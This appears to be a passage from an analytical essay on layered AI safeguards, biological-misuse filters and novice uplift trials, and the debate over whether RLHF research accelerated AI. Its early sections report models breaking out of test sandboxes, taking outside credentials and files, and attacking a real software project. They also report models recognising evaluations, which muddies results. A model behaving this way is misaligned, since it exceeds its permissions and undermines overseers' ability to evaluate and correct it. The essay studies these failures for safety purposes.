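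The break-ins during testing are a small example of layers of protection failing together. Anthropic had left out the cybersecurity safeguards it builds into released models, as is standard in tests of hacking ability. The instructions described the targets as simulated, which removed a reason for restraint. Both protections were missing because this was supposed to be only a test. The remaining protection was the sandbox, which was open to the internet. All four incidents happened in tests from one outside supplier, so a single error by that supplier could affect many runs at once.

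A developer who wants more protection should therefore look for a layer that fails for different reasons than its existing ones. A second monitor that reads the same written reasoning as the first will miss many of the same things. A block on outgoing connections works even if the model conceals its motives, but someone has to set it up correctly, as these incidents showed.

### Testing a layer directly

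We can learn almost nothing about whether a particular layer works from the absence of a catastrophe. In the first version of the calculation, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe during the period is 99.9 per cent with all three layers and 99 per cent with one missing. Someone who started out 50 per cent confident that the monitoring worked, rather than being useless, should be 50.2 per cent confident after one period without a catastrophe. They would need hundreds of such periods to learn much, and the models would change in the meantime.

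Alternatively, a developer can disable the other safeguards in a safe setting and test the remaining one alone. A monitor that misses one attempt in ten will miss about three of 30 staged attempts, while a useless one will miss all 30, so an afternoon of testing can distinguish them. This solves the problem of the missing control group, at least for safeguards that a developer can switch on and off.

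Anthropic has run a test of this kind on its own models, placing them in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recording how often they used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5, one of the models in the August report, did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for the later Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessors at finding security flaws, so the drop seems to reflect a change in how the models behave rather than a lack of skill.

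Anthropic rated the risk as "low" in August, when Mythos 5 was among its most capable models, and gave the same rating to the risk from Mythos 5.2 in November, although the rate of one kind of misbehaviour had fallen by a factor of more than twelve in between. The 39 per cent figure also supports METR's view that good behaviour wasn't the main reason Mythos 5 was low-risk, although taking a file from outside a sandbox is very different from sabotaging a company.

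But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in one of the institute's own tests, a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. If the same were true in the weakened sandbox, only 4 per cent of the scenarios would show how the model acts when it has not considered that it might be in a test. The overall misbehaviour rate of 3.1 per cent would then be compatible with a rate of zero in those scenarios, if none of the misbehaviour happened in them, or 78 per cent (3.1 divided by 4), if all of it did. The higher rate is twice the figure for Mythos 5.

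That calculation is an extreme case, since it borrows a figure from a different test, and a model that mentions the possibility of a test may not act on it. The sandbox results could also exaggerate the danger, because a model that thinks its surroundings are artificial may be more careless with them. This perhaps happened in the break-ins, where the instructions said that nothing was real. But newer Claude models have shown the same combination elsewhere. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed a test in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, and found that newer models attacked less often and more often said that they were being tested. The drop in attacks could be due to better training or to the models' greater awareness of being tested.

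An evaluator can compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but this helps only if the model states its suspicions. METR had already warned in 2025 that a model might learn to recognise tests without any written reasoning. Records of ordinary work avoid this problem because the work isn't staged. But what an evaluator can learn from them depends on the company's monitoring, which METR judged to be weaker than the public evidence suggested.

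## Filters on biological questions and a trial with novices

Besides monitoring its own models, Anthropic has to guard against some of the people who use them, and it does this partly with filters. A filter, or *classifier*, is a separate program that reads users' questions and the model's answers and blocks exchanges that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic first released a model with this protection, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Its staff could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous, though they had not shown that it was. In the company's own trials, beginners had done notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon when a model helped them. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, name this result as one reason for the stricter safeguards.

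OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as highly capable in biology. Three months earlier, the company had written in its *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe biological risks, even without safeguards.

### Four conditions for preventing an attack

A filter prevents an attack only if someone wants to carry one out, the model could give that person help that matters, no other source offers equal help, and no other obstacle would stop them. Let $T = 1$ mean that someone tries, $M = 1$ that the unfiltered model would supply the help they need, $F = 1$ that a working filter is on, $S = 1$ that another source would supply the same help, and $O = 1$ that some other obstacle would stop them anyway. Whether an attack happens is then

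$$A = T \text{ and } (\text{not } O) \text{ and } \big(S \text{ or } (M \text{ and not } F)\big).$$

Switching the filter off changes $A$ only when $T = 1$, $M = 1$, $S = 0$ and $O = 0$. If any one of these fails, the filter has no counterfactual impact, but the reason differs from case to case, and so does the outcome:

| What is different | Outcome with the filter on | What the filter did |
|---|---|---|
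| Nobody tries | No attack | It had nobody to stop |
| The model cannot help | No attack | It withheld useless answers |
| Another source offers equal help | Attack | It sent the attacker elsewhere |
| Another obstacle stands in the way | No attack | It was one of two protections |

In the third row, people get hurt even though the filter worked, because there is more than one source of harm. In the other rows, something else keeps people safe.

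The four conditions will seldom all hold at once. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as Mowshowitz summarises it, estimates the risk from well-resourced groups that might design new weapons with AI's help. It puts the chance that a given group makes an attempt at 1 to 10 per cent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 per cent, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5 to 20 per cent per decade. Multiplying even the highest figures gives 0.002, or 1 in 500, for each group. Mowshowitz thinks several of the figures are too low, given how often states have tried. But Anthropic also estimates that a 1 per cent annual chance of something as damaging as COVID-19 would mean expected losses of hundreds of billions of dollars, so a filter that almost never makes a difference may still be worth having.

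### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The condition about the model's help is the easiest of the four to test by experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested it in the summer of 2025 with 153 people in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant work. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Everyone took a four-hour lesson in using AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

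Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks without human guidance: measuring out small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which represents the essential steps in making a virus from its genetic code. The researchers used a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate, so that nobody carried out the whole process. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had made them.

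Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

Other results favoured the AI group. It had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7 against 62.5 per cent), though leaving out dropouts loses some of the benefit of random assignment. The AI group also finished growing their cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke the last four tasks into 22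 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis devised after seeing the results, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and participants who had the models thought less of them by the end than in the second week.

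The companies' safety classifiers were off throughout the trial, which makes it unusually informative about filters. One group had the models with no filter, and the other had what a user would be left with if a filter blocked every question about biology. The gap between the groups is therefore the most help that any filter on those models could have taken away from people like these, and for the core sequence the trial found no gap in the expected direction. The five people who succeeded with only the internet also illustrate the third condition, because no filter on an AI model would have stopped them.

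This result does not prove that the filters of 2025 were useless against novices. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If the true effect were at the top of the confidence interval, AI would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 17 per cent, and a perfect filter would have prevented that increase. Still, about 95 per cent of people with full access to unfiltered models failed, even in an equipped laboratory with the materials provided. A lone attacker would first have had to obtain the laboratory and materials, so a filter on a mid-2025 model is unlikely to have been the only thing preventing such a person from making a biological weapon.

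### Later models and better users

Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and a November 2026 reanalysis of their records gave a strong reason not to. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) asked whether people had failed because they lacked practical skill or because the models misled them. In the DNA task, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17, which takes no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had also requested wrong pieces, and participants' notebooks showed that 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Four more had the right pieces but used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did.

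Measured this way, the success rate at the hands-on stage was 41 per cent, compared with the 21 per cent implied by the original count. We can't know how the other 31 participants would have done with correct advice, since they may also have been clumsier. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. If bad advice was the obstacle, better models have been removing it, which makes filters more important as models improve.

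The gap between knowing and doing also appears in a study without laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 beginners biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of problems where a comparison was possible. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so a more skilled user could probably have got more out of them. Despite the safeguards, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. They were answering test questions, not planning attacks, so this doesn't show that the filters would have failed against a real attacker, but it is a reason to check that a filter works before asking what it prevented.

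Results from planning exercises are less alarming. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon, had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a search engine, some used an unreleased model, and some wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing how each had been produced. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Biological plans improved least, and the expert panel with the lower of two estimates gave the model-assisted ones an average 2.6 per cent chance of causing mass casualties.

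Amazon then changed the model's training, updated its content filter and ran the test again, and the radiological improvement fell below the threshold. This comes close to directly measuring the safeguards' effect, because the test was the same before and after. But it doesn't separate the filter's effect from the training's, and nobody tried to carry out the plans.

Neither the laboratory trial nor the Amazon study included people with real training. Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone who had completed a biology degree. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues looked for such a difference and found none, but they could test for it only on the cell-growing task, and nearly all their participants were beginners.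 So a filter could be redundant against most of the public but still matter a great deal against a few thousand graduates.

Even a large gain in novices' laboratory success would not raise the risk of an outbreak by the same proportion. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what they would conclude if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Novices would still face the other obstacles, and some of the risk does not come from novices who use AI.

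In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors instead concluded that companies should build filters before a trial proves the need for them. A good filter takes months to develop, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Developers also learn from early use how to stop blocking legitimate scientists. If this is right, the filters of 2025 may have made a difference even if they had no effect on attacks that year, because Anthropic and OpenAI had working filters when their models became more dangerous.

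### An antidote with no poison

Mowshowitz reports that traffic from outside contractors who rate the answers of Anthropic's models accidentally bypassed the company's biological filters for almost a year, because it was labelled as internal use. The lapse covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The absence of any known attack doesn't show that the filters are unnecessary. If one person in a million would attempt a biological attack, the expected number among 50,000 people is 0.05, and there is about a 95 per cent chance that the group contains no such person. With the filters on, the same number of people would almost certainly have produced the same result.

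Philosophers use the term *bogus prevention* for cases where someone guards against a threat that never existed, like the bodyguard who puts an antidote in unpoisoned coffee. The but-for test correctly gives the antidote no credit, but the more elaborate definitions do worse. Take the simplest version of the filter's equation, with a helpful model, no other source and no other obstacle:

$$A = T \text{ and not } F.$$

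Nobody tries and the filter is on, so $T = 0$, $F = 1$ and $A = 0$. By Halpern's 2015 definition, the filter and the absence of an attacker together are the cause of no attack, so the filter gets the same undeserved credit as the antidote. It gets even more credit under the NESS test, which counts it as a cause on its own because a working filter was enough to rule out an attack.

Halpern's remedy, ranking situations by how normal they are, works for the coffee because poisoning is abnormal. A more useful remedy for a company is to add a variable for whether the filter blocked an attacker. Let $B = T \text{ and } F$, and let $A = T \text{ and not } B$. In the actual case $B = 0$. If we hold $B$ at 0 and set $T = 1$, an attack happens, so the absence of an attacker is now a cause by itself. Pairing that absence with the filter then breaks Halpern's third condition, because the filter is superfluous.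 The filter can't be part of any other cause either, because an attack always requires $T = 1$, so this model correctly excludes it.

Companies can record the extra variable only partly. They can log that the filter blocked a question, but the log doesn't show whether a terrorist or a student asked it, and blocking thousands of students prevents no harm. The person's next action would be better evidence, such as whether they rephrased the question as coursework or tried to disguise it.

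A filter may make no difference because it blocked only students, or because it blocked a real attacker who then got the same help from another company. In the first case, the company could have left the filter off without danger, and showing this requires evidence about its own users and model. In the second case, showing that the filter made no difference requires evidence about other companies' models. The harm in that case is real, and filtering those models too could have prevented it.

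### When a rival offers the same help

Companies have written this second case into their rules. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions: it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately objected to the clause.

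By contrast, version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force in August 2026, sets out recommendations for the whole industry as well as the company's own plans, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic's risk report covers both the total risk from its models and the risk they add given that other developers exist.

The third of OpenAI's conditions is a but-for test. If ten companies have equally capable models and an attacker will use any model without a filter, the first company to drop its filter makes the attack possible. The other nine add nothing to the risk when they later drop theirs, so each of them could honestly meet the condition. Once all ten filters are gone, every company can truthfully say that restoring its own would change nothing, even the first, whose decision to drop its filter did make a difference at the time.

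OpenAI's fourth condition limits the damage. If every company had to stay more protective than the one it was responding to, none could use the clause to become less protective than the least careful developer, and the clause could not start a decline by itself. But if even one developer had no such rule, all the others could lower their safeguards to just above its level.

Derek Parfit rejected this way of counting in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. One of the mistakes is to think that if an act is wrong because of its effects, only its own effects matter. He too uses the case of two gunmen who fire fatal shots at the same moment. The mistaken view implies that neither gunman did wrong, because neither shot left the victim worse off. Parfit answers that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts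 that together harm people.

He needs to limit who belongs to the group, or else any bystander could be added to the two gunmen. He proposes that the group that does the harm is the smallest one for which the harm would not have happened if all its members had acted differently. (Halpern's third condition limits causes in a similar way.) In the case of the ten companies, the smallest such group is all ten, including the nine whose models the attacker never used. If a model tells people only what a search engine would, no AI company is to blame under this principle, because the harm would have happened even if every AI company had acted differently. The laboratory trial suggests that for novices making a virus in 2025, AI companies were not far from that position.

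The objection to Parfit is that no company decides what the group does. Anthropic can't put a filter on a rival's model. If the rival will offer the same help regardless, Anthropic's filter turns away honest biologists and saves no one, and it is hard to see why anyone should bear a burden for that. Another of Parfit's own examples supports this objection. Four people must work together to raise a lift and rescue a hundred trapped miners. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and elsewhere you could save ten people alone. Parfit says you should save the ten. He also says that when a benefit needs several contributors, each ought to contribute if they believe that enough others will, which a company may have good reason to doubt.

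So the reply succeeds if its premises are true. The gunmen seem wicked partly because they would have lost nothing worth having by holding fire, whereas a filter does have drawbacks. But the premises are demanding. The rival's model has to give the same person equal help, and a company with the most capable model can hardly claim that. The attacker also has to find the rival's model and switch to it. If nine in ten attackers would do so, the filter still stops the tenth. And the rival's conduct has to be independent of the company's own, but OpenAI's clause exists because developers respond to one another.

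A company also shouldn't assume after an attack that its own model was unnecessary. If the attacker had consulted two models, each company would be inclined to say that the other's answers enabled the attack. Dyrkolbotn proposes treating a possible cause as preempted only when independent evidence supports it, which here would mean something like the attacker's chat records.

Researchers could test the claim of equal help before any attack. One group of participants would get the leading model with its filter on and the best unfiltered model from anyone else, and another group would get the leading model with its filter off. If both groups did equally well, the filter would be redundant for people like them. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, but most of that was fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there.

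## Whether research on human feedback sped up AI

Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training AI models, because he wanted to make AI safer. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, which brought a lot of investment into AI. Critics therefore argue that safety research sped up the technology it was supposed to make safe. Part of Christiano's defence is that others would have used RLHF, or something nearly as good, before long. This is a claim about *replaceability*, the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing, and how soon.

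A newly trained language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. In RLHF, people mark the better of two answers from the model. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers as people would. The developer then trains the language model by trial and error to give answers that score highly. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Much of the dispute is about how good a chatbot OpenAI could have built with imitation alone.

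### From safety project to product

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he began working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He thought the simplest plausible way to make AI do what people want was to have people judge its actions and train it to do what they would rate highly. He expected this to run into trouble, because people can't always judge an action's consequences and a model might behave well until it was too late to correct it. The remedies he had in mind, such as having AI systems help people judge, also involved learning from expensive human feedback. Most machine-learning researchers thought such feedback would cost too much to be practical. Christiano wanted to show it was affordable so that people would start working on the harder problems.

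The work began at OpenAI in 2017, with agents learning simple behaviour in simulated environments. Geoffrey Irving, who joined that year, built a larger team to apply the method to language models, and the team finished its first project in 2019. Christiano then led the team until the method seemed ready for products. Colleagues used the method to make InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 that follows instructions. Meanwhile, John Schulman's team at OpenAI was building WebGPT, which answered questions by browsing the web. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI during these years, reports in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) that ChatGPT drew on both projects, and that a researcher from the team called it "WebGPT minus the Web".

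### Ten billion dollars

Christiano published his defence in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He wrote that RLHF did not yet matter much to companies' profits, because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder tricks could fix many obvious faults. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, was baffled. He replied that ChatGPT had done as much to advance AI as $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF, the only substantial difference he saw between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

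Habryka also doubted that anyone else had been about to do the same. By his count, a year and a half had passed since GPT-3, and no other capabilities-focused lab had its own RLHF pipeline. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The gap was actually about two and a half years, so rivals had even longer to act than he thought.

Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3 and that OpenAI had made ChatGPT much easier for ordinary people to use. The public was astonished because it had not noticed how good language models had become, and it would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He thought a ChatGPT trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

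His evidence was head-to-head comparisons of two OpenAI models, which suggested that text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, was only modestly better than text-davinci-002. But other commenters explained that text-davinci-002 had also learned from human feedback, in a simpler way, by imitating the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest. The comparisons therefore show roughly how much RLHF added over the simpler method, but they are little evidence of how a chatbot made without any human ratings would perform.

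Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was counting, and said he could probably accept that estimate. He estimated that such an increase might take one to two weeks off the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. He put the effect at less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for everything else, he thought that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

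Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected more of ChatGPT's $10 billion to go directly towards AGI, which might make each dollar three to five times as effective as the average dollar invested in AI. He also allowed for a small chance that the race between Google and Microsoft would matter far more than the money. Another commenter thought his total was too high and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies together, which would make $10 billion a fifth of their spending.

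GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT, which allows a rough check on both estimates. If GPT-4 would have caused the same rush, as Christiano supposed, then without ChatGPT the rush would have started 15 weeks later. Christiano's estimate implies that 7 to 27 per cent of that delay would have carried over to AGI, while Habryka's implies 53 to 107 per cent. The top of Habryka's range exceeds the full delay, so it can be right only if GPT-4 would have caused a weaker or later rush, or if the early start changed the race in some lasting way.

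These estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, and RLHF was only one part of that. Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit, or at least 4 to 8 weeks. In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. His figure covers only his own contribution and Habryka's covers everyone's, so the two don't directly contradict each other.

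### Why effects can add up to more than the total

Christiano first objected that Habryka's way of counting would give every cause too much credit. He argued that Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the existence of OpenAI also mattered, and that all such causes together could account for no more than 100 per cent of the variance in AI investment. Later in the exchange he corrected himself, saying that shares of variance add up to 100 per cent but effect sizes need not.

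Variance measures how far a quantity tends to stray from its average, using squared distances. Suppose that 100 independent causes each push AI investment up or down by $10 billion. In billions of dollars, the variance is

$$100 \times 10^2 = 10{,}000,$$

and the standard deviation, its square root, is 100. The 100 effects add up to $1,000 billion if we ignore their direction, yet investment typically strays by only $100 billion, because some causes push it up while others push it down. Each cause explains 1 per cent of the variance.

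This makes Habryka's claim easier to believe. He estimated that the success or failure of products could move AI investment by $50 billion to $125 billion in a year, and worked out that $10 billion was 8 to 20 per cent of that. If we treat his range as a standard deviation, $10 billion accounts for between $(10/125)^2$ and $(10/50)^2$ of the variance, or 0.6 to 4 per cent. The most successful AI product of its time could plausibly account for that much.

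(Effects can also exceed the total when causes depend on each other, as when neither of two founders could have started a company alone.)

### How much earlier, and at what price

Christiano's other correction to the $10 billion was replaceability, which he called "a huge correction term". He suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT had moved forward in time, and by how long. The same question gives a general measure:

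$$\text{impact} = \text{how much earlier it happened} \times \text{cost or benefit per unit of time}.$$

Suppose that having RLHF draws an extra $5 billion a year into AI, which is half of Habryka's $10 billion treated as a yearly sum. Without the safety researchers, someone else would have developed it eventually, but we are unsure when:

| Wait for a replacement | Probability | Contribution to the expected wait |
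|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 60% | 2.4 months |
| 1 year | 30% | 3.6 months |
| 4 years | 10% | 4.8 months |

The expected wait is 10.8 months, or 0.9 years, so the research drew in an expected $4.5 billion. The most likely wait, four months, would give only $1.7 billion, while the one-in-ten chance of a four-year wait accounts for 44 per cent of the expected total. The probabilities are invented, but in other cases too, a small chance of a long wait can account for much of the expected impact. A researcher can therefore be right that "someone would probably have done it within months" and still have a large expected impact.

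If others would have developed RLHF four months later, then any benefits, too, came only four months sooner because of Christiano's team. Habryka complained that people who worked on RLHF had told him their work probably would not have happened without them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it could do little harm because others would have done it. A reader of Ngo's post calls it "accounting fraud" to claim that only the good effects depended on the work.

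Christiano says he never doubted that someone would develop RLHF, and claims only that doing it early let researchers start sooner on what came next. But he admits that this helped less than he had hoped. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to start working on a smaller version of GPT-3, and was off by a factor of about 100 in scale. Most of the follow-up work did not go well with GPT-3 either. He calls this the most compelling argument against his work's impact, since researchers could have studied something else while they waited for others to develop RLHF. This admission may matter more than the estimates of weeks lost, because even a small loss needs some benefit to outweigh it.

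Researchers also disagree about whether AI arriving earlier is harmful or beneficial, and by how much. Christiano argues that holding back RLHF would have created an *overhang*, a stock of unused potential. People would have underestimated AI for longer, then rushed to catch up. He thinks this would have cancelled most of the benefit of going slower. Ngo replies that progress normally builds on earlier progress, so an early start leaves time to do more later. He adds that safety researchers have used overhangs to justify speeding up one input after another, each time assuming that some other input would hold AI back.

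One reply to Ngo is a narrower version of the argument. Early progress brings dangerous AI sooner, but the world will have less computing power when it arrives, so the last and most dangerous stretch may take longer. Someone who expects most useful safety work to happen in that stretch could reasonably accept an earlier date to make it longer. This reasoning fails if early success attracts enough investment to build the computing power just as fast, and the boom that followed ChatGPT makes this a serious possibility.

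### Who else was ready

Whether a backup existed depends on which event we imagine removing. By November 2022, several systems could have taken ChatGPT's place. DeepMind had Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which Habryka left out when counting rival labs. Google had LaMDA, a conversational model trained without RLHF. Anthropic had a working assistant, and Ngo credits the company for not releasing it before ChatGPT. Its decision to wait complicates the claim that someone else would have gone first. Still, with so many systems so far along, someone would probably have released a public chatbot within months.

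If we instead imagine that OpenAI's research from 2017 onwards never happened, we can't assume that all of these replacements would still have appeared, because later work would have changed too. Projects that grew out of the original research are poor evidence of what would have happened without it. Irving led the work on Sparrow after moving from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he also helped to persuade colleagues to take language models seriously. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI too.

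Better evidence would be a team with no such connection that was working towards the same method, but neither side of the dispute has named one. Computer scientists had trained simple agents on human judgements in the 2000s, so the basic idea was not unique to OpenAI. But nobody else seems to have been in a hurry to try it on large language models. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has said he expected RLHF to fail with these models because it "seemed too easy". His own staff had to prove him wrong, even though his lab is famous for reinforcement learning, so other labs might have taken a while to try it.

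Commercial incentive is the best argument on Christiano's side. Start-ups selling language models were already raising money at billion-dollar valuations, and any company whose chatbot embarrassed it would have looked for a remedy. But Habryka recalls that before ChatGPT, Christiano had used the same reasoning to predict that RLHF would not matter much commercially, because otherwise more people focused on capabilities would already have been working on it. In 2023, Christiano argued that others would have done it once it mattered. This may well be true, but it means the replacement would have come after companies saw the need, and ChatGPT was a large part of the reason they saw it.

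### The Sydney test

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing. The chatbot, which became known as Sydney, soon began insulting and threatening users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took it as an example of what would have happened without Christiano's research. He called Sydney economically unviable and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

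A commenter agreed with Gwern that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a great deal, but LaMDA and text-davinci-002 didn't, even though neither had been through full RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find to provoke it. Because Sydney differed from ChatGPT in at least three ways, we can't tell from its behaviour how much was due to the missing RLHF.

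Sydney suggests that the average quality of answers is the wrong thing to compare. One commenter guessed that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers and more to prevent its worst ones, and a large company deciding whether to launch a chatbot cares a great deal about the worst ones. That would explain why Christiano saw only modest gains in side-by-side comparisons while Habryka thought RLHF made the difference between a product and a scandal. But Microsoft did launch Sydney, so without RLHF, companies might have released worse chatbots at about the same time, although Microsoft might have been more cautious if ChatGPT had not already been a success.

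Ngo cites another result against Christiano. OpenAI reported that raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo adds that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning, but OpenAI's statement does not say so. If the larger model had not been fine-tuned, the result shows only that RLHF beats no fine-tuning, which Christiano never denied. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, also objected that the smaller model had been trained to please raters like these. Ngo at first thought this changed little, then conceded that it could greatly reduce the smaller model's apparent advantage.

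### When the replacements share a motive

Ngo's main argument in 2026 is that the replacements had safety motives too. Irving and Anthropic's founders said they were working for safety. Schulman had co-written an early paper on AI safety, and he presented WebGPT partly as a safety project, arguing that a model able to look things up would be more honest. People with safety motives were therefore behind all three of the chatbots that might have come first, and many of these people justified their work by saying that someone else would do it anyway. Ngo calls the result a colossal failure of coordination. In an earlier post, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), he describes the general habit as "jumping down the slippery slope".

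Each of them could have been right about his own work, just as each of ten companies can truthfully say that its own filter would stop nobody while the other nine have none. The answer changes with the size of the group we remove:

| What we remove | What could have replaced it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release | Claude, Sparrow or GPT-4 | Months |
| OpenAI's research on RLHF | A later team, probably prompted by commercial need | Perhaps a year or more |
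| Everyone who entered AI because of safety | Google, Meta, Microsoft and universities | Perhaps several years |

The delays are rough judgements. For the last row, one reader of Ngo's post gives 24 to 48 months as an upper limit on how much the whole safety community accelerated AI. This is compatible with the few days Christiano estimated for himself alone.

Schulman's case is the hardest to judge. Christiano thought Schulman would have built something equally good anyway, because he worked on reinforcement learning and wanted to make useful things. Habryka thought Schulman might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. If Christiano is right, Schulman would have done similar work without the safety motive, and its absence would have caused only a short delay.

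Ngo recommends that people choose as if they were deciding for a much wider group than themselves. This would have stopped the researchers from excusing one another, but it doesn't settle what they should have done. Another reader applied the rule and reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that if everyone who worries about AI leaves the labs, only people who don't worry will build it. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a response to Ngo, adds that the group may have been too small to change the outcome. If safety-minded staff need half of a lab's workforce to win a dispute but have only a twentieth, coordination alone won't help them.

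### Histories without a safety movement

To judge the whole movement, we have to imagine AI without it. Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how people can supervise capable models, accepts that he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and says he should change course if those choices made things worse. But he wants the benefits counted as carefully as the harms. Today's models mostly reason in readable text, and they could cause far more havoc than they do. Marks thinks safety research deserves some of the credit for this. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of that to luck.

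One short story imagines a world where nobody took the dangers of advanced AI seriously and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never existed. Language models still appear, as a dull feature of cloud computing, and spread through back offices in 2025. Companies see little reason to pay for training on human preferences, so the models are blunt and customers learn to work around their faults. Then Google, Microsoft and Chinese companies discover that larger models work much better, and scale them up within a couple of years on the much faster chips of 2027. By the time people see safety as urgent, they have handed most decisions to systems they don't understand.

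The story is useful because it describes what takes the safety movement's place, which critics and defenders of RLHF often leave out. It also shows how a slower start could still be followed by a worse ending. But its author admits that it isn't evidence, and the ending depends on more than the movement's absence. In the story, regulators also push ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, into licensing its technology, so chips become plentiful just when companies want them. The absence of safety researchers doesn't make that likely. With scarcer chips, the same world might have started and finished slowly, with more time to notice problems.

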